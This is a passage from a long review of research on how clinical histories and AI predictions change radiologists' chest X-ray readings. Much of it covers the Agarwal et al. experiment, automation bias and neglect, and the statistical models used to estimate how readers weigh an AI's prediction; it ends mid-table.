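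The radiologists may have reasoned well even though they recommended extra tests for healthy women with a lump. A lump makes cancer more likely, and a reader who recommends tests more readily for women who have one will find more cancers but also cause more false alarms. It is more worrying that Elmore and colleagues found no overall improvement in either diagnosis or recommendations. Perhaps the histories carried little information about these women, whom the researchers had selected partly by what their mammograms showed. Or perhaps the histories were informative but the radiologists didn't use them well, in which case a formula that added the histories to the blind readings could have done better. With only 18 cancers, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

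The radiologists read five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten changed their diagnosis and one changed a recommendation about biopsy. Five cases are very few, and some changes may have had nothing to do with the history, because radiologists often change their answer when they reread the same image. The three who read the children's X-rays for Norman and colleagues without any history read them twice, a week apart. In half of the rereadings, they changed their answer on at least three of the five features.

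### When the request is wrong

In ordinary practice nobody sends radiologists false histories on purpose, but requests are often incomplete or inaccurate. *Integrity of clinical information in computerized order requisitions for diagnostic imaging* (Lacson, Laroya and colleagues, 2018), the study mentioned in the introduction, compared spinal MRI and abdominal CT requests from an academic hospital with the referrers' notes. Relevant information was missing from 81% of the requests, and 42% disagreed with the notes. The four radiologists who checked the requests thought the faults could have affected the interpretation in 43% of cases, but the planning of the examination in only 8%. Nobody tested these judgements by rereading the images with better requests.

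Requests don't seem to have improved much since. *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)* graded how complete requests for hospital inpatients were, and gave 53% of the requests a D and only 8% a grade above C. Requests for routine checks, such as an X-ray to see whether a chest drain is in the right place, were especially likely to be incomplete.

A clinical history that lacks a detail may leave the radiologist little better off than if she had read without it, and one with a wrong detail can leave her worse off. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), in *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists*, had two radiologists read each of 50 consecutive patients' CT scans before and after seeing the clinical information. The radiologists changed 19 reports. Leslie and colleagues could check 15 of these against what later happened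 to the patient, and found that ten had become more accurate and five less. In three of the five, the clinical information was wrong.

Misleading information can have a much larger effect when researchers make it misleading on purpose. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review: Bias in imaging studies*, describe an experiment in which 129 people at a medical conference judged camera images of the inside of the stomach. Two of the cases were identical but came with misleading background information, and only 23% of the people gave both the same diagnosis. The review excluded studies that simply gave or withheld an individual patient's history, so it doesn't test whether a truthful history helps.

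A formula can't detect a wrong history either, and its answer will be wrong as a result. But a blind reading makes the mistake easier to repair. Suppose the fever and cough in the example above turn out to belong to another patient. If a blind reading is on record, the doctor can take out the factor of 4 and return to 27%, but if the radiologist knew the history when she read the film, somebody has to read it again.

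### Giving both readings the history

Irwig and colleagues call the usual comparison of informed readings with blind ones naive. An informed reading may be more accurate only because the history itself helps predict the disease, even if the radiologist sees nothing more on the image. The treating doctor has the history anyway, so the combined accuracy of the reading and the history is what matters for the patient.

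Irwig and colleagues therefore add the prior information to both sides of the comparison:

1. Collect a blind and an informed reading of each image, and record the prior information separately.
2. Pool the blind readings with the prior information.
3. Pool the informed readings with the same prior information.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two combinations.

The pooling can use a simple decision rule, for instance calling a patient positive if either source is positive. It can also use logistic regression, which in its simplest form estimates the weights a, b and c in

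log-odds of disease = a + b × prior information + c × reading

The regression estimates them separately for blind and informed readings. An informed reading already contains some of the prior information, so b will tend to be smaller for informed readings, which guards against double counting. If the informed combination is still more accurate than the blind one, the prior information helped the reader get more out of the image. If it is less accurate, the prior information made her reading worse.

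The invented clinic from the introduction can illustrate both the naive comparison and the pooled one. One informed reader interprets the films exactly as well as the blind reader and adjusts her probabilities correctly for the history. A second informed reader overreads the films of patients with a fever and a bad cough, which raises her sensitivity in that group from 79% to 85% but lowers her specificity from 70% to 50%. Her probabilities still correctly reflect the history and her error rates.

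| Reader | AUC of the reading alone | AUC after pooling with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Informed, reads the films equally well | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Informed, overreads after an alarming history | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In the naive comparison, both informed readers beat the blind one. After pooling, the careful informed reader does no better than the blind reader, because she saw nothing new on the films. The informed reader who overreads does worse than the blind reader, although her result in the naive comparison would have seemed to support showing the history.

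Irwig and colleagues applied the method to ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, using the mammogram as the prior information. According to Boone and colleagues, two experienced readers interpreted the scans of 480 women, half of whom had cancer. In the naive comparison, the AUC was 4.6% higher when the readers could see the mammogram. The difference was much smaller once Irwig and colleagues combined each set of readings with the mammogram findings. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from information in the mammogram itself, which a formula could have added afterwards.

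This result removes most of the advantage of informed reading in that study, but it doesn't show that seeing the mammogram made anyone read the ultrasound worse. The study also covers only one disease and two readers, and a mammogram contains much more information than most request forms. A hospital that files the ultrasound reading without pooling it would still get a more accurate reading by showing the reader the mammogram.

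The same doubt applies to many of the older studies of clinical history. For instance, part of the rise in AUC that Song and colleagues found may come from what the patient's chart alone would have predicted. This explanation fits the fracture studies less well. A drawing that marks where a foot hurts does little by itself to distinguish a broken foot from a bruised one, so combining it with a blind reading by formula would probably have improved accuracy very little. Readers who had the drawing found more fractures because it showed them where to look.

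Boone and colleagues also report advice from Irwig's study that researchers evaluating a new test should show readers the standard test's result only if the standard test is both sensitive and specific, because readers may give too much weight to a test they know well. Few clinical histories would meet that standard.

### What a blind reading loses

The main objection to blind reading is that no formula can restore guided search, which seemed to account for most of the history's benefit when Berbaum and colleagues varied when the history was given. The pooling method can detect such a loss, because the informed combination would then perform better, and the ultrasound study showed little sign of one. But the person holding an ultrasound probe has usually chosen where to look before anyone reads the images, so a study of readings may miss much of the value of guided search.

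A blind reader also has expectations. When radiologists in the study by Norman and colleagues reread the children's films without a history, they changed their answers on all five features in 16 of 150 rereadings. In 14 of those 16, all five answers moved in the same direction, towards bronchiolitis or away from it. If the radiologists had judged each feature independently, that should have happened about once. They were evidently forming an overall impression and fitting the features to it, even though nobody had asked them for a diagnosis.

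Such impressions may come partly from the other cases the radiologist is reading. Boone and colleagues review an experiment in which six radiologists looking for blood clots in the arteries of the lung detected 60% of them when one case in five had a clot, and 75% when three in five did. A larger study of chest X-rays found that the prevalence of abnormalities had no significant effect on overall accuracy, though they were never present in more than 28% of its cases. Withholding the history may therefore replace an expectation about this patient with a vaguer one about patients in general.

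Blind reading is also awkward to organize. The radiologist may have already read the request to choose the type of scan, and the image itself can reveal an earlier operation. Radiologists write their conclusions in words, usually after reading the history, so clinics rarely have blind readings that a formula could use. Clinics would have to ask radiologists to rate each possible finding numerically before opening the request. Someone would also have to turn the history into numbers, which is hard when it is only the word "Trauma", and estimate the formula's weights from many patients whose true diagnosis is known.

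Reading the history only after forming a first opinion, as Elmore and colleagues recommend, is a simpler compromise. The radiologist can then go back and search the place where the patient hurts, which a formula cannot do. The CT radiologists in the study by Leslie and colleagues worked in this order, and of their changes that were checked, twice as many improved the report as made it worse. But Berbaum and colleagues found little benefit from a late history, so a second look may not fully replace a first look with the history in mind. Keeping the first opinion on record would at least let the treating doctor see how much the history had changed it.

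An image-only AI avoids some of these practical problems because its prediction is already a number produced without the history. A hospital could combine that number with the history or with a radiologist's reading. But like a radiologist who hasn't seen the history, the AI can't use it to decide where to look in the image.

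## The experiment that varied both the history and the AI prediction

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether radiologists know something useful that the AI doesn't, which partly determines whether hospitals still need a radiologist for every image. The same experiment tested whether seeing the AI prediction improves radiologists' readings, which determines whether hospitals should show it to them. The researchers randomly chose which cases came with the clinical history and which came with an AI prediction, then compared the readings with an expert panel's judgement.

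Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' readings slightly closer to the panel's answers. Seeing the AI prediction moved their readings closer to the prediction but, on average, no closer to the panel's answers, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

### Cases, readers and training

The cases came from 324 adults with a possible chest condition who had been treated in Stanford University's healthcare system. None had an earlier X-ray on file. Radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI prediction, or with both. The history consisted of the referrer's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI predictions came from the CheXpert network, which had not been trained on any of these X-rays.

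The radiologist moved a slider to show how probable each possible finding was. Labels divided the slider into six bands, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". Unless the radiologist had ruled the finding out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings for which the AI gave predictions: airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something looks wrong with the heart or the space between the lungs).

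The 227 participants were practising radiologists, about 14% of them based in the United States. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and the researchers paid these companies between $7.50 and $13 per case. Some participants could win a $120 bonus, and their chance of winning rose as the probabilities they gave got closer to the panel's answers. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools before.

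Before starting, the participants read instructions, watched a video and saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions. The instructions said that the AI used only the X-ray and gave figures for its accuracy. The participants then had to answer a set of questions correctly. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% said it was unlikely to help in practice. If the participants used the AI badly, general distrust was probably not the main reason.

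The readings are public in a dataset called Collab-CXR, which Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. It covers 104 findings and includes the time spent on each case, a log of clicks and slider movements, and each panel member's answers. Anyone can link the readings to the X-rays and histories, which Stanford provides separately. Other researchers have since used the data to check and extend the results.

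### Why there were three designs

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing a group who see the AI prediction with a group who don't would take a very large number of expensive participants. The researchers therefore had each radiologist work both with and without the AI. They can only see how the AI changes a radiologist's reading of a particular X-ray if she reads it both ways, but she may remember the patient the second time.

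No single design avoids both problems, so the researchers used three:

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, none of them twice | Never shows the same patient with and without the AI |
| Repeated cases | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember a patient or an earlier AI prediction |
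| Second look | 35 | 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | Can't separate the effect of the AI from that of looking again |

The new-cases design gives the cleanest average effects because memory can't affect the readings. The repeated-cases design shows how a given radiologist changes her mind about a given patient, which the researchers needed to study how she weighs the AI prediction. It took several months, so they ran it with staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, who could commit to all four sessions. Two weeks may be too short to forget an AI prediction, so in the second-look design radiologists always read each case first without the prediction and then with it.

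Two weeks seems to have been long enough. In the repeated-cases design, readings moved towards an AI prediction that was on the screen, but not towards one the radiologist had seen in an earlier session. Neither that design nor the new-cases design showed any sign that practice improved the quality of readings, though it did make them faster. This makes it less likely that a benefit from looking again distorted the second-look results.

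The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. The plan for the repeated-cases design, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022), called for 30 to 35 radiologists, and 33 took part. Five months later, Agarwal (2022) registered a plan for the other designs under the same title. It called for 200 radiologists to read new cases and 50 to take a second look, but the designs fell short of those targets.

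### How far a reading is from the panel

Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years of experience, set the diagnostic standard. They read all 324 cases with the history but without the AI. The researchers counted a finding as present if the radiologists' average probability for it was above 50%, and as absent otherwise.

The main measure of performance is the deviation from that standard, which is the absolute difference between the radiologist's probability and the panel's answer (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent). If she says 30%, her deviation is 0.30 when the panel says the finding is absent and 0.70 when the panel says it is present.

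A lower deviation on this measure can mean better judgement or just lower probabilities. The panel considered the two main findings present in only 14.7% of cases, so someone who put every slider at 0% without looking at the X-rays would have an average deviation of 0.147. The radiologists averaged about 0.22. Their assessments were still useful, but they gave honest probabilities in doubtful cases. When a finding is less likely than not, an honest probability has a higher expected deviation than an answer of 0%. The bonus used squared errors instead, which reward people for stating what they actually believe.

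### The average effects

These are the averages in each condition for the two main findings, calculated from the effects Agarwal and colleagues report. The times exclude the second-look design.

| What the radiologist saw | Deviation from the panel | Distance from the AI prediction | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.212 | 154 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 0.211 | 162 |
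| X-ray and AI prediction | 0.229 | 0.172 | 160 |
| X-ray, history and AI prediction | 0.221 | 0.173 | 167 |

The history reduced the deviation by 0.009, or 4.0%, moving the average reading about one percentage point closer to the panel's answer. The effect is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 points, so the true benefit could be almost nothing. The effect is also much less striking than the gains in the older fracture studies, as one might expect with real histories and a form that covers every finding.

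Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' readings 18.3% closer to it. But their deviation from the panel rose by 0.003, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.005 to a worsening of about 0.01, which rules out a large average benefit on this measure.

The history seemed to help by about the same amount whether or not radiologists saw the AI prediction. The interaction, meaning the extra effect of having both together, was 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. But its standard error was 0.005, more than half the size of the history's benefit, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large reduction in that benefit when the AI prediction is shown.

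The radiologists evidently also noticed things in the X-ray or the history that the AI had not picked up. Among cases with similar AI predictions, radiologists who hadn't seen the prediction still gave higher probabilities when the finding was present than when it was absent. A formula that combined their readings with the AI predictions ranked cases better than the AI alone.

### Good rankings and high numbers

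Surprisingly, radiologists moved towards an AI that is better than most of them but did not improve. This may be partly because "better" refers to a different measure. The 78% figure comes from the AUC (0.85 for the AI), which depends only on the order of the ratings, while the deviation depends on their actual values.

The AI predictions seem to have been too high. In the new-cases design, they averaged about 31%, while the panel found an airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and a cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. A radiologist who moves her probabilities towards the AI's may rank her patients better but still be further from the panel's assessments, because most of her patients are healthy and her probabilities for them have gone up.

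There is some evidence that this happened. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings, dividing the data into five groups by the radiologists' AUC without the AI. In the three groups with the highest AUCs, the AI prediction raised the AUC by 0.065, 0.022 and 0.033, and none of these gains appears to be due to chance. In the two groups with the lowest AUCs, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the AI prediction helped or hurt. Each AUC pools all 15 findings, though, so some of the improvement could come from learning which findings are common rather than from better distinguishing patients who have a finding from those who don't.

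Radiologists also did slightly better with the AI on a third measure. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, turned every probability into a yes or no at 50% and counted how often the 227 radiologists agreed with the panel on the same 15 findings. They agreed 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it, which is about 5% fewer disagreements. The gain is modest, and the test is undemanding because most of the findings were rare. For 13 of the 15, the panel's average rate of positive cases was 4.3%, so a reader who always answered "absent" would have agreed with the panel more than 95% of the time on those.

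The AI prediction did not bring radiologists' probabilities closer to the panel's, but it may well have helped them rank patients more accurately. Better ranking is of little use to a doctor who acts on the stated probability unless someone also corrects the probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's probabilities by converting them into the rates at which the panel actually found the condition, and the average effect of the AI was still zero. However, they estimated the correction from all four experimental conditions together. If radiologists' probabilities were too high only when they saw the AI prediction, this correction would not fully remove the error.

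### Where the AI helped and where it harmed

The average effect of zero combines gains in some cases with losses in others. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel, and most of the benefit came from these cases. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, seeing it moved them further from the panel and led them to make more wrong treatment recommendations. There were too few cases with high probabilities to tell what effect the prediction had.

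Yu and colleagues sorted the same kind of data by how wrong the AI was, measured against the average probability of the panel. Here a positive number means that the radiologists' own error fell, in percentage points:

| Error of the AI prediction | Improvement in radiologists' readings |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 |
| 20 to 40 points | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 points | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 points | −6.6 |
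| Over 80 points | −16.8 |

Roughly four fifths of the readings are in the top row. The gains in that row, averaged over all readings, come to a little over half a point. The losses in the other rows were less common but larger, and they offset most of those gains, so the average improvement was less than a tenth of a point.

Anyone who gives the AI any weight will do worse when it is badly wrong, and even an ideal reader accepts this in return for doing better in other cases. But these radiologists gained little overall, because they followed the bad predictions far enough to cancel nearly all the benefit of the good ones. The readers in the 1986 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues had largely resisted wrong suggestions, which radiologists apparently found harder to do with AI predictions.

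The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists still improved by 2.7 points when they saw an AI prediction that was 20 to 40 points too low, but got worse by 2.9 points when it was too high by the same amount. One explanation is that unaided radiologists tended to give higher probabilities than the panel, so even a prediction that was too low often moved them closer to the panel's.

The AI prediction also affected whether radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up. Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography* compared readings with both the history and the AI prediction to readings with only the history. The odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 56% higher with the AI prediction when the AI's confidence was in the upper half of its range, and 12% lower when it was in the lower half.

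### Does a bad patch prove bad reasoning?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that radiologists who reasoned correctly, with correct beliefs about the AI, could not have got worse for a whole range of AI predictions. Such radiologists should expect to gain from free information, as Good proved. But a rise in the deviation doesn't quite establish that the radiologists reasoned incorrectly or had wrong beliefs about the AI, because a sensible radiologist doesn't try to minimize the deviation.

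Suppose that ten patients have similar X-rays and the same AI prediction, and three of them have an opacity. Without the AI, the radiologist gives each patient a 20% probability of having one. The AI prediction leads her to raise it to 30%, which matches the actual rate. Although her estimate has improved, her score is worse, because her average deviation has risen from (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.38 to (3 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.42.

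The count of wrong recommendations has a similar weakness because it weights false alarms and misses equally. The typical radiologist in the experiment thought a miss was about twice as bad as a false alarm, and a reader with those priorities will sometimes knowingly risk a false alarm to avoid a miss.

The direction in which the readings moved is better evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the correct probability given both the radiologist's own reading and the AI prediction. When the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%, the correct response was on average to lower the probability, but the radiologists raised it. This is a mistake on any measure, provided the panel's answers are right and the estimate of the correct probability is good.

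### Confident and uncertain radiologists

The researchers also sorted cases by what the radiologist had said without the AI, using the two designs in which she read the same patient with and without it. The AI prediction helped when she had been uncertain and did harm when she had been confident that the finding was absent. Chance alone could produce much of this pattern, so it may not be a reliable guide to when to consult an AI.

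Suppose a radiologist's estimate for a particular healthy patient varies from day to day, and is 10% half the time and 30% the other half. Her second estimate will average 20% whatever she said first. So even without AI, she will seem to get worse if she started with a confident 10%, and to improve if she started with a less confident 30%.

Yu and colleagues showed that this effect, known as regression to the mean, can be strong in these data. When they used the same cases to measure a radiologist's unaided error and her gain from the AI, radiologists with larger errors appeared to gain much more. When they used separate cases for the two, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The results grouped by the radiologist's confidence have the same flaw, because her unaided reading is used both to sort the cases and as the baseline. The repeated-cases design could avoid this,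 because each radiologist read every patient twice without the AI, once with the history and once without. One reading could be used to sort the cases and the other as the baseline. The results grouped by AI prediction don't have this problem, since the AI's output doesn't depend on the radiologist's reading.

Predicting which radiologists benefit is also hard. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specializing in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who would improve. Martin had more success by considering accuracy together with calibration, meaning how close a radiologist's average confidence was to her actual accuracy. With the other trait held equal, radiologists gained more if they were less accurate or better calibrated. The calibration result makes sense, since someone who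 knows how often she is wrong has a better idea of when to defer. But a typical difference between radiologists in either trait changed the gain by well under one percentage point, and the calibration result was no longer significant when Martin used other common measures of calibration.

### Changing the yardstick

The panel members had the clinical history when they read the X-rays. This could favour radiologists who also had the history. If "fever and cough" leads both the panel and a participant to interpret a faint shadow as pneumonia, they will agree even if the patient doesn't have it. Giving the panel the history also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because its predictions can't reflect anything the panel learned from the history.

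Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the panel with the other participants. For each radiologist, they averaged the readings of everyone else who had seen the same case without the AI, once using readings made with the history and once using readings made from the X-ray alone. They also tried several other versions of the panel's standard. The effects below are changes in the deviation, so a negative number means an improvement.

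| Diagnostic standard | Effect of the history | Effect of the AI | Radiologists the AI beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (main analysis) | −0.009 | +0.003 | 78% |
| Other participants, with the history | −0.014 | +0.008 | 43% |
| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 | +0.019 | 48% |
| Panel, finding present above 30% | −0.011 | −0.001 | 78% |
| Panel, clear-cut cases only | −0.004 | +0.007 | 61% |
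| Panel's average probability, not rounded to yes or no | −0.007 | −0.006 | – |

The standard errors are all 0.003 or 0.004, so an effect has to reach roughly 0.006 to 0.008 before it stands out from chance.

The measured benefit of the history depends heavily on who sets the standard. It is largest when readers are compared with participants who also had the history, and it disappears when they are compared with participants who did not. Readers would produce this pattern if they agreed best with people who had the same information, whatever the truth is. The X-ray-only standard is also biased, but against the history, because it counts every correct use of the history as an error. The two results therefore don't show which estimate of the benefit is right.

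The AI beats 78% of the radiologists when experts set the standard, but fewer than half when either group of participants sets it. The history explains little of this drop, since the AI does only slightly better when the standard comes from participants who hadn't seen the history than when it comes from those who had. Whether experts or ordinary participants set the standard matters more. The experts and the AI may both be closer to the truth, or the participants may share habits that make them look good when they are judged by one another.

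The AI's advantage also varies by finding, even when the panel's judgment is the standard. It beat 89% of the radiologists at recognizing atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but only 43% at pneumothorax and 42% at edema (fluid in the lungs).

Agarwal and colleagues call their results qualitatively robust, partly because the alternative standards agree with the panel in at least 88.9% of cases. That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because most findings are absent and any two standards will agree about those. The panel considered the two main findings present in 14.7% of cases and the participants with the history in 11.0%. If the panel and the participants disagree in about 11% of cases, the participants must have agreed with only about half of the findings the panel considered present. They differed even more on whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, with the panel saying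 yes in 19% of cases and the participants in 51%.

The AI prediction has no sizeable average benefit under any of the standards. Its largest improvement, measured against the panel's unrounded probabilities, is 0.006, which is borderline significant. In most versions, confident predictions still help and uncertain ones still do harm.

### Other checks on the history effect

The history effect also shrinks to 0.002 when the researchers first correct each radiologist's probabilities, and it is not significant in the clear-cut cases. The registered plan for the new-cases and second-look designs named three groups of findings as equally important: all findings, all those with AI predictions, and the broad ones with AI predictions. The main result covers only the last group. For the other two, the history reduced the deviation by about 0.001 and 0.002, with standard errors of about 0.001. Smaller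 reductions are expected there because rarer findings leave less room for improvement, but a clear result in only one of three groups is reason for some caution.

Radiologists who could win the accuracy bonus were no more accurate than the others. They seemed to move further towards the AI prediction (0.054 versus 0.033), but a joint test of all the differences between the two groups was not significant.

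Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effects using only the first condition each radiologist worked in, when no earlier condition could have influenced her. These estimates did not differ significantly from the main ones, but their standard errors are about four times as large, so the check had too little power to detect an effect as large as that of clinical history.

The participants were probably typical radiologists. When they had the history but not the AI prediction, they disagreed with the panel on the two main findings 19.4% of the time, the same rate as the radiologists who originally reported on these patients at Stanford. So the modest benefit of the history is unlikely to be due to participants reading carelessly because they knew no patient depended on them.

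The remaining doubt is about the panel's answers. Having the same five experts reread the X-rays without the history would show how much their answers depend on it. It would not show which set of answers was correct, and no test exists that could determine this for most of these findings.

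## How radiologists weigh the AI prediction against their own reading

The AI in the experiment ranked patients better than most of the radiologists did, and they moved their assessments towards its predictions, yet on average they got no closer to the panel's answers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. The second error matters more because it can turn a right decision into a wrong one, while the first mostly loses the benefit of a good prediction.

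### The updating equation

The log-odds sum from the introduction describes how someone should combine two sources. To describe how people actually combine them, Agarwal and colleagues give each part of the sum its own weight, a method they take from the economist David Grether:

log-odds with the AI = b × log of the AI prediction's likelihood ratio + d × log-odds without the AI

The last term is the radiologist's own reading, which already reflects the X-ray, how common the finding is, and the history if she has seen it. A radiologist who correctly combines her reading with the AI prediction has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio among patients whose X-rays made the same impression on her.

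Automation neglect means that a radiologist gives the AI prediction less weight than her own reading (b is smaller than d), and automation bias means that she gives it more (b is larger than d). Both terms depend only on how the two weights compare. A radiologist with both weights at 0.5 therefore shows neither, although she is too cautious about all evidence and her probability estimates are too close to 50%.

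Signal dependence neglect means using the likelihood ratio that holds among patients in general, as though the reader's own impression of the X-ray gave no clue to what the AI would predict. A reader can make this error while also giving the AI too little weight. She can also be misled by a particular prediction while underweighting the AI overall, so the harm that Yu and colleagues found from badly wrong predictions doesn't by itself show automation bias in this sense.

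### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have an opacity. A radiologist estimates a 30% chance that one patient has an opacity, then sees an AI prediction of 50%. The AI is well calibrated in this clinic.

Half of all patients with an AI prediction of 50% have an opacity. Their odds are 1, compared with 0.25 for the clinic as a whole, so the likelihood ratio among patients in general is 4. But the radiologist needs to know what a prediction of 50% means for patients whose X-rays look like this one to her. Suppose the clinic sees 1,000 of them, 300 with an opacity and 700 without. The AI tends to give high predictions to such X-rays too. It gives 50% to 70 of the 300 patients with an opacity and to 210 of the 700 without one. Of these 280 patients, 70 have an opacity, which is 25%, down from 30%. The likelihood ratio for them is 0.78, so the AI prediction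 is weak evidence against an opacity, because 50% is fairly low for an X-ray that already looks suspicious.

The table shows how her estimate changes with different ways of using the prediction. The last row uses the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the experiment. Logarithms are natural, and the figures are rounded.

| How she uses the AI prediction | AI term | Own term | Sum | Probability |
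|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Combines it correctly | −0.25 | −0.85 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Allows for the shared image but underweights the AI (b = 0.26, d = 1) | −0.07 | −0.85 | −0.91 | 29% |
| Neglects the shared image, full weights (b = 1, d = 1) | +1.39 | −0.85 | +0.54 | 63% |
| Neglects the shared image, estimated weights (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | +0.36 | −0.75 | −0.39 | 40% |

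With the estimated weights, she raises her probability to about 40% when she should have lowered it to 25%. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted once the probability reached about 33%. At that threshold, the AI leads her to recommend treatment or follow-up for a patient she would rightly have left alone without it.

### Why too little weight does no harm by itself

If a radiologist uses the right likelihood ratio and gives her own reading full weight but gives the AI prediction too little, the prediction moves her log-odds only part of the way from her own reading to the correct value. If her log-odds cross her decision threshold, the correct value is also past it, because it lies further in the same direction. So whenever the AI prediction changes her decision, she switches to the one a perfect reasoner would make. She misses some changes she should have made, but on average she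 does no worse than she would without the AI.

A radiologist who gives the AI prediction too much weight can overshoot the right answer and cross a threshold that the right answer doesn't reach.

The argument for the underweighting reader strictly works only if d, the weight on her own reading, is exactly 1. A weight of 0.88 raises a 30% estimate to 32% even when the AI prediction is worthless, which could put her above a threshold of 31%. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close to 1, which seems reasonable because the shift is so small, although their standard error of 0.01 means the difference from 1 is unlikely to be chance.

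Neglecting the fact that the radiologist and the AI read the same image is more dangerous, because the likelihood ratio among patients in general can move her estimate in the wrong direction, as it does in the example. Her decision can then get worse but not better. If the ratio moves her estimate in the right direction but is too strong, she may overshoot, and whether that hurts depends on her threshold. She is sure to benefit only if the direction is right and the ratio is no stronger than it should be. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who gives the AI any weight, however small, while neglecting the dependence between its reading and hers will make worse decisions for some combinations of readings.

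In the example, underweighting the AI partly offsets the other error, so she ends up at 40% instead of 63%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their readings worse if they aren't also taught to allow for the shared image.

The same neglect can make an AI harmful on average, and not only for some patients. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the cost for someone who is estimating a quantity instead of answering yes or no:

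average loss = 1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T², where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

The three τ terms are the precision (one divided by the variance) of what the person knew beforehand, of her own observation and of the AI's estimate. λ is the overlap between her observation and the AI's estimate. If λ is zero, the second term disappears and treating the sources as independent adds no loss. Suppose the precisions are 1, 3 and 2. Without the AI, her loss is 0.25. With the AI, it is 0.17 if λ is 0, 0.22 if λ is 0.5, and 0.28 if λ is 1, so the AI harms her if the overlap is large enough.

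### Estimating the weights from paired readings

To estimate b and d, Agarwal and colleagues need a radiologist's log-odds with the AI prediction, her log-odds without it, and the likelihood ratio. The first two come from the sliders in the two designs where she read the same patient both with and without the prediction. For the two main findings, 68 radiologists provided 11,420 such pairs of readings. The researchers count any probability below 5% as 5% and any above 95% as 95%, because 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds.

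The likelihood ratio is harder, since nobody can observe what impression an X-ray made on a radiologist. The researchers let the probabilities she gave without the AI stand in for it, and use Bayes' rule to rewrite the term they need:

log of the likelihood ratio = log-odds given both sources − log-odds given her own reading

The researchers estimate the log-odds given both sources with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trees predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unaided probabilities, the AI predictions and the radiologist's identity. The researchers require only that a higher probability from either source never lowers the estimate, and they don't assume a particular formula for how the sources interact. An earlier version of the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues,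 from November 2025, used a random forest instead and found the same two errors.

The researchers divided the patients into 20 groups and made predictions for each group with trees trained on the other 19, because testing the trees on the same patients used to train them would overstate their performance. The benchmark for correct reasoning therefore uses predictions for patients the trees were not trained on. However, the researchers also used these groups to choose the trees' settings, which they say may cause mild overfitting. They had no separate set of patients for a final test because recruiting more radiologists would have cost too much.

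A radiologist's reading of the same X-ray also varies from day to day. If her unaided reading was unusually high by chance, her reading with the AI will tend to be lower whatever the AI predicts, and d will look smaller than it is. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use other radiologists' readings of the same case as instruments, because those readings reflect what the X-ray shows but don't share her chance errors. They choose b and d so that the errors left over in the equation are as unrelated as possible to the instruments. They say this correction changes the size of the estimates but not the general conclusions.

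The method assumes that, among patients with the same true answer and the same stated probabilities, whatever else the radiologist noticed is unrelated to the AI prediction. Nobody can check this directly, and it could easily fail. For example, she might give one patient a probability of 30% because of a skin fold that looks like an opacity, and another patient 30% because of a faint but real shadow. The AI prediction may differ between the two, and her number doesn't show which of them she saw. Including her probabilities for the patient's other findings should capture some of what her main answer leaves out, but probably not all of it.

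### Three candidate models

The researchers compared three kinds of reader. The first ignores the fact that she and the AI are reading the same image. The second takes into account her own reading of the finding in question. The third also takes into account her readings and the AI predictions for the patient's other findings, and she would reason perfectly if b = d = 1. The J-statistic measures how strongly the remaining errors are related to the instruments, so a lower number means a better fit.

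| What the reader allows for | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
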